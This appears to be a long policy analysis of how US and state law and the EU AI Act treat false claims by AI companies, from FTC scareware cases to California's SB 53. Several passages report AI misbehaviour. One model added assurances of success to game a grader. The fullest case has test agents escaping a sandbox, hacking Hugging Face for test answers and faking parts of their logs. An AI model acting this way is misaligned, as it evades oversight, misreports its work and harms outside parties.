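Restoro's business depended on false results, because customers who saw a clean scan would have had nothing to repair. An AI system's false test report doesn't sell anything so directly, and customers resent it when they find out. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40% of users' messages about such reports, compared with 18% in other conversations. Unlike Restoro, an AI developer therefore has a reason to reduce false reports.

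OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training a model to report when it takes shortcuts or breaks instructions, though a model can't report an error it doesn't recognize. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the method, the model invented something and admitted it in 39.2% of cases across five hallucination tests, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its inventions. It also confessed to inventions it hadn't made in 11% of cases, so about a fifth of its confessions were false.

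Developers can also cause the problem by accident. If a developer rewards a model whenever a grader judges the job done, and confident wording easily sways the grader, training will favor confident wording. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, an AI system that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores but not its accuracy. It isn't obvious whether the FTC would call such an error a technical limit or a design decision, since the developer chose the reward but not the falsehood. Calling it a technical limit becomes less believable if the developer discovers the effect and keeps using the same grader.

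Suppose the mushroom app's AI model ends each answer with "Compared with 12 reference photographs", but for one answer in 20 it made no comparison. At first nobody at the company knows. The sentence already misleads customers, but the FTC would probably treat it as a technical error. In March an engineer checks the answers against the logs and reports the 5% rate to the managers. In September the answers still end with that sentence, and the only warning is that the app can make mistakes.

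The company would then have little excuse, because this error is unusually easy to fix. Although nobody knows how to stop an AI model from ever misidentifying a mushroom, the company could program the app to display the sentence only when the log shows a comparison, or delete the sentence altogether. Many false reports about an AI system's own work are also easy to prevent, because the system's software can check them automatically. "Technical limits" are therefore a weaker defense for an invented test run than for a wrong answer about history.

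To prove what the company knew, the FTC would want the engineer's report and the managers' replies. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has more unusual evidence in his defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI, which Google failed to end in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) explains that Starbuck relies on a chatbot's alleged statements implicating Google to show that the company knew the AI's statements about him were false or recklessly ignored the risk. This evidence is weak because a chatbot that produces false statements about Starbuck may also produce false statements about Google.

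No court has decided how long a company may take to fix a false report after discovering it. The FTC would probably not have pursued the mushroom company if it had corrected the sentence by May. Office Depot kept using PC Health Check for about four years after an employee warned about it.

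## Would the penalties used against scareware deter AI companies?

The scareware cases led to large awards, but the FTC collected only part of the money and has since lost the legal power it used to win the largest one. In 2012 a federal judge in Maryland ordered Kristy Ross, who bought advertising for Innovative Marketing, to pay $163,167,539.95. The Fourth Circuit affirmed the judgment in *Federal Trade Commission v. Kristy Ross* (2014). In 2024, Restoro and Reimage agreed to pay $26 million. An AI company tempted to exaggerate will probably care less about the size of these awards than about its chance of having to pay one.

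### When an individual has to pay

Ross was a vice president of Innovative Marketing. The judge had already ruled that the company's advertisements were deceptive, so her trial was only about whether she was personally liable. The Fourth Circuit held that the FTC must prove two things about an individual:

- The person took part directly in the deceptive practices or had authority to control them.
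- The person knew or should have known about them. The FTC can show that the person actually knew, was recklessly indifferent to the deception, or suspected it strongly and deliberately avoided finding out.

Much of the evidence against Ross came from chat logs. She told staff to "add aggression" to some advertisements and to remove the word "advertisement" from others, and she threatened to fine a department for unfinished work. Ross argued that the FTC should have to show that she controlled the specific practices and actually knew about the fraud. The court rejected that standard, partly because the FTC might then win orders only against empty companies while the people who ran them went free.

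Under this test, an executive at an AI company could be liable for approving a 98% accuracy figure after an engineer explained that it came from tests on a different kind of text. An engineer who ran those tests honestly and had no say over the advertising probably would not be liable.

The FTC won its judgment against Ross, but by July 2023 she had "not paid a penny", according to the Fourth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Kristy Ross* (2023). She had refused to appear at her trial, and her whereabouts were unknown. The FTC's *Corrected Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2023) describes how she spent some of the proceeds, including nearly $30,000 at Harrods in 2008. According to the FTC, two of her co-defendants, Marc D'Souza and his father Maurice, settled in 2011 for $8.2 million. That is about 5% of the judgment against Ross.

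A large AI developer couldn't disappear like this. It has offices, investors and bank accounts in the United States, so the FTC could collect a judgment if it won one.

### How much of Restoro's money reached buyers

In March 2025 the FTC sent 736,375 PayPal payments to customers of Restoro and Reimage, totaling more than $25.5 million. The average payment was about $35, which is within the price range of the software but far less than any of the technicians' plans cost.

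Customers accepted just over $13.1 million, or about half the money. The FTC then mailed checks to those who had not accepted their payments. People had only 30 days to redeem the PayPal payments, and some may have ignored the email offering them money over a computer repair scam because they suspected it was fraudulent.

The gap matters to buyers but has little effect on deterrence, because Restoro and Reimage had already paid and companies don't ordinarily get back money that buyers leave unclaimed.

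### The Supreme Court's limit on refunds

The judgment against Ross relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows a court to issue a "permanent injunction" and does not mention money. Ross argued that the judge therefore had no power to order refunds. The Fourth Circuit called her arguments "not entirely unpersuasive" but rejected them because every other federal appeals court to consider the question had done so.

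According to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously adopted Ross's reading that Section 13(b) does not authorize restitution (returning buyers' money) or disgorgement (giving up profits). The case concerned a payday lender named Tucker, whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. After the ruling, Ross asked the courts to cancel her debt, but they refused because her case had closed years earlier.

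Before the AMG ruling, Section 13(b) was the FTC's main way to recover money for a first violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Volkswagen repaid car buyers more than $9.5 billion under settlements it reached with the FTC and other authorities before the ruling. If an AI company deceived buyers on that scale today, the FTC could still use Section 13(b) to ask a court to stop the deception, but not to order refunds.

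The FTC can still seek money on other grounds. Morgan Lewis' *FTC Cannot Seek Equitable Monetary Relief in Section 13(b) Cases* (2021) lists violations of existing orders, knowing violations of FTC rules, and dishonest or fraudulent practices.

The FTC's second count against Restoro alleged that the company's telemarketers had broken the Telemarketing Sales Rule. Section 19 of the FTC Act lets a court order refunds for breaking such a rule, even if the company did not know it was doing so. (The FTC must prove knowledge only if it also seeks a civil penalty.) The second count therefore gave the FTC a claim to money that the first count alone did not. The FTC similarly accused Air AI of breaking the rules on telemarketing and on selling business opportunities.

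Many AI products fall outside these rules. If the mushroom company sells its app through an ordinary app store, without telemarketers or promises of income, its "95% accurate" claim probably violates only Section 5. The FTC would then have to use the longer route under Section 19.

### What would a reasonable person have known?

On the longer route, the FTC must first win an administrative order telling the company to stop, as Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains. It must then sue in federal court, which can order refunds only if the FTC shows that a reasonable person would have known, in the circumstances, that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

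A claim can be deceptive regardless of what the company knew, but the company's knowledge matters when the FTC seeks money this way. The test is what a reasonable person would have known, so a company can't avoid paying by arguing that it was unusually naive. The test still helps a company that exaggerated in good faith.

Cox would have had trouble with this test, since any reasonable person would know it is dishonest to sell a list from a data broker as the product of overheard conversations. Workado would have had a better defense, because its 98.3% figure came from actual testing. A court might have found the company careless rather than dishonest for applying the figure to other kinds of writing.

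Treating an honest mistake less harshly than fraud is reasonable. But a refund is not much of a punishment, and a customer who paid Workado $49 a month lost the same amount whether or not the company believed its claims.

The test may also slightly discourage companies from checking their own products. A company that never tests its AI won't have emails in which an engineer warns that the advertised figure is wrong. The substantiation rule encourages testing, because it makes a claim unlawful if the company has no evidence for it. A company that ignores its doubts therefore makes it easier for the FTC to win an order but may make it harder to win refunds.

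### The Intuit decision

A court decision in March 2026 put the first stage of this route in doubt. The FTC had accused Intuit of advertising its tax software, TurboTax, as free when most taxpayers did not qualify for the free version. The agency first asked a federal court in California for a preliminary injunction and lost, then brought the case before its own administrative law judge and won a 20-year order.

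In *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Fifth Circuit threw out that order. It reasoned that a charge of deceptive advertising closely resembles a traditional claim of fraud or deceit, which the Constitution requires a court to decide. The FTC does not have to prove intent or damage, but the court thought the two still shared a "common core", a false statement about something that matters. In June the Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

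The Fifth Circuit covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but the decision could have a much wider effect. Under the FTC Act, a company may appeal an administrative order in any circuit where it carries on business or used the challenged practice. Intuit, which is based in California, appealed in the Fifth Circuit. An AI company that advertises nationally could do the same.

Under Section 13(b), a federal court can order a company to stop a deceptive practice but can't order refunds. To get refunds, the FTC needs an administrative order, which a court may now overturn on appeal. GALA's *Intuit v. FTC Reshapes Deceptive Advertising Enforcement Authority* reports that Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, has indicated that the agency will avoid administrative consumer protection cases. If it does, the FTC will seldom be able to recover money for a first violation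 unless the company broke a rule or agrees to pay.

### What AI companies have paid

Companies still agree to pay. Cox and its two suppliers settled for $930,000 two months after the Intuit decision, although the FTC would have had only a "limited path" to that money in court, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). The table compares four outcomes.

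| Company | Amount ordered | Amount payable | Conduct terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air AI and its owners | $18 million | $50,000 | May not sell business opportunities or make false claims when selling anything else |
| Cox and two suppliers | $930,000 in total | $930,000 | May not misrepresent their marketing services, use of voice data, consumers' consent or geographic targeting |
| DoNotPay | $193,000 | $193,000 | Needs evidence to claim that its service performs like a human professional; must notify past subscribers |
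| Workado | Nothing | Nothing | Needs evidence for claims about its detectors; must notify customers |

The FTC suspended most of the judgment against Air AI because the company and its operators could not pay. CFO Dive reports that they allegedly took about $19 million from customers. The $50,000 payment is about a quarter of 1% of that, and a fifth of the $250,000 that some individual buyers allegedly lost. The ban on selling business opportunities may matter more to Air AI's owners than the payment, since it stops them from selling the same kind of scheme under another name.

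Even full refunds would be a weak deterrent if the FTC rarely caught anyone. Suppose a false accuracy figure earns each company that uses it an extra $1 million, and the FTC catches one company in ten. If that company returns the full $1 million, companies that make the claim still gain $900,000 on average. The penalty would have to be $10 million to remove the incentive, but Section 19 does not allow punitive damages.

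However, a company with a working AI product has less to gain from lying than Restoro, whose sales depended on false results. The mushroom company might lose only a few customers by changing "95%" to "85%", so even a small expected penalty could persuade it to use the right number.

### The price of breaking an order

A company under an FTC order faces a much greater risk if it repeats the deception. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation (the 2025 maximum), and the FTC doesn't have to show that the conduct was dishonest. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Workado paid nothing for its first offense, but if it advertised an untested accuracy figure for 30 days, it could owe about $1.6 million.

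For the largest AI developers, $1.6 million a month would be a minor expense, but the FTC can argue that a company committed many violations each day. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 FTC privacy order.

The threat of penalties depends on what the order covers. Workado's order concerns claims about its AI detectors, so a false claim about a different kind of product might count as another first offense. Air AI's order has a broader ban on misrepresentation.

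### Cases that last longer than the products

AppEsteem warned Reimage about its call center in October 2018, and the FTC filed its case and settlement in March 2024, more than five years later. FTC investigators had made their last purchase in August 2022, 19 months before the filing.

The AI cases have been somewhat faster. Cox began selling Active Listening in 2023, and the FTC finalized its order in August 2026, about three years later. The FTC's January 2025 order against DoNotPay required the company to notify people who had subscribed as early as 2021, so that case also took at least three years after the conduct began.

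An AI company may replace its main model more than once in three years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and had moved on to GPT-6 by late 2026. A company could advertise a false figure for one model, replace the model six months later, and make most of its sales before the FTC finished investigating. The FTC also generally has only three years from the conduct to begin a case that could lead to refunds under Section 19.

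Delay can also destroy evidence. Restoro used much the same sales technique for years, so investigators could still observe it long after the first warnings. But once a developer withdraws an AI model, outsiders may be unable to run it. The FTC could reduce this risk by testing products and saving the results as soon as it opens an investigation, or by asking what evidence the company had when it made the claim.

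A late order can still be useful because it usually covers the company's future products. The order against Workado, for example, applies to future detectors as well as the one the company advertised as 98% accurate.

### How many cases can the FTC bring?

DLA Piper counted the Cox case as the thirteenth AI-washing case the FTC had filed since 2024, or roughly one every two months. Thousands of companies sell AI products, so most can reasonably expect never to face one.

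The FTC is also shrinking. It had the equivalent of 1,292 full-time staff in 2024 and 1,225 in 2025, according to the FTC. Congress approved 1,100 for 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*, and cut the agency's funding by about 10%, from $425.7 million to $383.6 million. These totals include staff who review mergers and bring competition cases. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the agency planned for 551 employees to work on consumer protection, down from 583. It has asked for 1,183 staff in total for 2027.

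The Commission has five seats, but only two were filled in early December 2026, both by Republicans. President Trump fired the two Democrats in March 2025. Melissa Holyoak later left to become a US attorney in Utah, and the first nominee for her seat withdrew after months without confirmation, according to *Former Subprime Auto Lender Tapped for FTC* (Dayen, 2026). Trump then nominated Mufarrige, who would be the third Republican. His Senate hearing was due on December 1, according to *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026).

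Two commissioners can still approve cases, but they are less independent than their predecessors. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire FTC commissioners at will. Wiley's *U.S. Supreme Court Allows President to Remove FTC Commissioners* (2026) explains that the FTC Act had allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Rebecca Slaughter, one of the fired Democrats, said that Congress had wanted commissioners to serve as watchdogs, "not as lapdogs of the president", according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC* (2026).

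Presidential control could weaken deterrence for companies the president favors and strengthen it for those he dislikes. Some evidence already suggests that the White House influences the FTC's work on AI. The agency withdrew its order against Rytr after the White House told it to review such orders, and its draft policy on AI accuracy "closely tracks" the administration's wider AI agenda, according to *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026). The FTC has still pursued large companies. Godoy notes that it sued Uber, Amazon, Live Nation and Dollar General over alleged deception while Mufarrige led its consumer protection work.

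The effect on any one AI company is therefore hard to predict. A developer might exaggerate because it expects friendly treatment from the current administration, but the next president could appoint commissioners with different priorities. A company that expects to be in business for decades has to consider future administrations as well as the current one.

### Why an order can deter without a large payment

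The publicity may cost a company more than the settlement. Workado paid nothing, but potential customers would probably remember the FTC's unfair comparison of its detector to a coin toss. Publicity should matter more in business markets, where buyers often research a supplier before signing a contract. Seven of the last eight AI-washing cases counted by DLA Piper involved claims made to businesses.

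Required notices reach customers who missed the news of a settlement. Workado had to email customers about its settlement, and DoNotPay had to warn past subscribers about the limits of its legal service. A customer who learns that an advertised figure lacked proper evidence may cancel or ask for a refund.

In most states, customers can also sue under laws similar to Section 5, which doesn't itself allow private lawsuits. The FTC's complaint gives their lawyers a detailed account of what to look for, but they would still have to prove the allegations, because companies that sign consent orders usually don't admit them. Many technology companies also require private arbitration, which can prevent customers from suing together over small losses.

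These pressures work best on a company with a reputation to lose. A start-up with few assets can close or change its name, and Air AI's operators settled for a tiny fraction of what they had allegedly taken. A major AI developer hopes to sell to the same hospitals, banks and government departments for years, and it would have to explain an FTC order to all of them. Any later false claim covered by the order could also bring penalties. Advertising a slightly higher accuracy figure is probably not worth that risk to such a company if it believes the FTC might bring a case.

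## What can other laws do that a deception case cannot?

A company can avoid most of the risk of an FTC order by claiming very little. Suppose the mushroom company deletes "95% accurate" and "safe" from its shop page and sells the app as "Mushroom Identifier, $4.99". The name still implies that the app can identify mushrooms, but the page no longer tells buyers how often it is right. Section 5 doesn't require the company to measure the app's accuracy or publish the result. The FTC could argue that selling the app is unfair, but its best evidence would be that people had already eaten poisonous mushrooms the app misidentified.

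Several newer laws try to close this gap for the largest AI developers by requiring them to publish safety information and penalizing them if it is false.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its penalties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers have five main duties.

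| When | What a large developer must do |
|---|---|
| At all times | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Within 30 days of an important change to the plan | Publish the new plan and the reason for the change |
| By the time it releases a new model | Publish summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved |
| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally |
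| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Report the incident to the state |

The plan must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could be dangerous, how it reduces the danger and how it uses outside testers. SB 53 does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough, so a developer could probably comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

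The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It bars large developers from misstating whether they are following their plans. Because the ban does not mention customers or what they would buy, California could enforce it without showing that any customer had read the statement.

SB 53 is more lenient than Section 5 in one respect, because it excuses a developer's false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This excuse covers only statements, so the state can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to follow its own plan, even if the developer sincerely believed it was complying.

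Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. Even for the smallest company that can face the penalty, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. But the penalty applies to a first offense, whereas the FTC usually needs an order in place before it can seek civil penalties for a deceptive claim.

The law's largest limit is its definition of catastrophic risk. It covers only the risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades human control. This definition would probably exclude a chatbot that gave dangerous advice to hundreds of teenagers in separate conversations, or a coding agent that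 invented test results.

Many deception cases are weakened because the best evidence is inside the company. SB 53 helps by barring developers from preventing employees who work on these risks from reporting a violation to the attorney general, or punishing them for doing so.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* warns that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. Companies can't avoid it completely, since they have to publish their plans and test summaries, but the warning may be right about interviews and blog posts, where speaking is optional.

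### Comparing a plan with what the company did

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own published plan required. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the plan required special safeguards for any model with a "high" cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach that level.

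OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It acknowledged that its plan's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence and relied on substitute tests.

This dispute is much narrower than an argument about whether ChatGPT is safe. An investigator would have to interpret one passage in the plan, find out which safeguards were running on the release date, and perhaps examine the substitute tests. These are mostly questions about documents and records, like whether ControlScan had checked a website before giving it a seal.

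The dispute also shows a weakness in letting companies write their own plans. A developer that expects someone to compare its plan with its conduct has a reason to write a vaguer plan, just as advertisers have a reason to avoid exact figures. The founder of the Midas Project complained that the law requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the level of detail in these plans among the choices California still has to make.

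The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have won any penalties under SB 53. In August the chair of the Assembly's consumer protection committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying" with the law, Mission Local reported.

### A hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned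 that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

A state official told lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Another reading of the hack is possible, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception.

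The public learned about the hack because the two companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but according to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Unlike a claim that a model is "safe", these claims describe a process, and monitoring records could show whether they were true. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*,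 reports OpenAI's response that the state had singled it out over a problem every major developer has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the hack.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much a company can keep private when no law requires it to disclose. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Subpoenas can force a company to hand over records, but an investigator has to know what to ask for. If SB 53 had required a report each time a developer lost control of a model, the state could have noticed the pattern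 long before it sued.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to her office, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with a third in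 Illinois, which also relies on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. The rules normally apply to models whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must meet these requirements even if they never advertise their models as safe.

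The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

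These powers are largely untried. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts such research. If they are right, European law, like California's, would have a gap at the stage when developers know least about what a model will do. The test results also go mainly to regulators, so buyers may never see them.

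### Can the FTC override state AI laws?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter truthful outputs. The FTC responded with its draft statement on accuracy, whose main example is a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The draft suggests that a developer worried about liability in Colorado might change its system's answers without telling users. This would deceive users, and wanting to obey state law would be no defense. The FTC concludes that Section 5 may override a state law that requires such conduct.

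The developer could obey both laws by telling its users what it changed. Suppose it adjusts software that ranks job applicants because the software had been marking down older people. It could explain the adjustment prominently to the employers who use the software. Under the FTC's own draft, a clear enough disclosure prevents deception. The two laws would truly conflict if Colorado required the developer to hide the adjustment.

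Arnold & Porter notes that the FTC has another argument. Federal law can override a state law that obstructs its purpose, even if a company could obey both. The FTC might say that Colorado's law pushes developers into changes that are too complicated to disclose fully. This argument is weaker, because an employer needs to know the effect of a change, which can be simple even if the change is complicated.

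The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), joined by 20 colleagues from other states and the District of Columbia, objects that a policy statement cannot override state law. Only Congress or the courts can decide that question. The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly displace state laws.

The FTC's theory poses little risk to SB 53, because the law requires developers to publish information but not to change any output. Congress is a bigger threat. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Its sponsors have not formally introduced the bill.

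### Investors, competitors and the advertising industry

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which sold voice AI for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed its product eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that most orders still needed human help. Investors may also care about promises that few customers notice, such as how much computing power a developer devotes to safety. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose major risks to their business, but they don't usually have to publish a product's test results.

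Competitors can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal trademark law. Samsara, which sells AI dashcams for trucks, sued its competitor Motive in January 2024, partly over advertisements based on a study that Motive had paid for. In the study, Motive's camera warned drivers about unsafe behavior 86% of the time, compared with 21% for Samsara's. Unlike most customers, a competitor has the money and expertise to repeat such a test. However, the competitor generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, while the FTC can win by showing that the seller had no evidence. A competitor may also keep quiet about a weakness that its own product shares.

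The National Advertising Division, an industry body, asks advertisers for their evidence and publishes its conclusions. In April 2025 it recommended that Apple change or drop the words "available now" in advertisements for Apple Intelligence, because Apple had advertised some of the features before releasing them. Apple disagreed but said it would comply. The division can't fine anyone, though it can refer a company to the FTC for refusing to cooperate. Like a competitor's lawsuit, the division's review starts with an advertisement, so it is unlikely to affect a company that advertises nothing about accuracy.

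### Should outside testing be compulsory?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required leading AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two narrower bills. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent organizations that assess AI models, according to Senator McNerney's office. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor, but they could give "independently audited" a more definite meaning, because an investigator could check whether the auditor was registered and had met the registry's standards. The FTC used a similar check against companies that falsely claimed to belong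 to Privacy Shield.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would go much further. They would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Newsweek reports that California lawmakers introduced their own bills on independent oversight in December.

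David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The concern is that large companies will support rules that only they can afford. Suppose an outside evaluation costs $5 million for each model. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on one evaluation, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%.

A revenue threshold would address much of this objection. If the rule applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, as SB 53's penalties do, the same evaluation would cost at most 1% of a company's revenue. But a small company could then release a dangerous model without any outside test, a possibility that SB 53 acknowledges. A threshold also wouldn't stop large developers from promoting standards that suit their own methods, which is a good reason for someone else to choose the tests. The proposed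 waiting period could even help smaller competitors by slowing the leading companies.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favors disclosure over approval before release, because disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and lets lawmakers respond to risks that have actually appeared. This is a fair argument against fixed technical rules, since researchers still disagree about how to test a general chatbot. It is less persuasive against a basic duty to let outsiders test a model and publish what they find. The Hugging Face hack was a risk that had already appeared, and the outside researchers could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

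### What would reach the mushroom company?

The table compares how each tool would treat a developer that makes no claims about accuracy or safety.

| Tool | Must the developer test? | Must it publish the results? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC deception case, competitor's lawsuit or industry review | No | No |
| Securities law | No | Only if they reveal a major risk to investors, and usually only if it is a listed company |
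| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only as its own plan provides | In summary, for catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful models | Mostly to regulators |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes, with outsiders involved | Depends on the law that Congress writes |

SB 53 does the most to make developers disclose information publicly, and the EU AI Act does the most to make them test their models. Neither law's rules for powerful models would affect the company behind "Mushroom Identifier, $4.99", which has little revenue and probably trained a small model on photographs. Someone could still eat a poisonous mushroom because the app misidentified it. A law that required the company to test its app would have to apply based on what people use the app for, as the rules for medical devices do, rather than how much computing power went into the model.
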